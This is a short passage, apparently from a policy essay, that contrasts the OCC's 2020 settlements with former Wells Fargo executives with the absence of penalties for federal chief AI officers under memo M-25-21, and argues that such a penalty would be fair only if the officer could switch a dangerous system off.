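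Banks and federal agencies also differ in what happens to reviewers who fail. In January 2020, the OCC announced settlements with several former Wells Fargo executives, according to the Republican staff. Stumpf paid $17.5 million and accepted a prohibition order. Hope Hardison, who had led human resources at headquarters, paid $2.25 million. Loughlin, the chief risk officer, who had seen the danger before most of his colleagues but could not give Tolstedt an order, paid $1.25 million. A federal chief AI officer who lets a dangerous system run faces no such penalty under M-25-21. A penalty would give the officer a reason to object, but unless the officer could also switch the system off, it would be unfair and would probably scare off good candidates.
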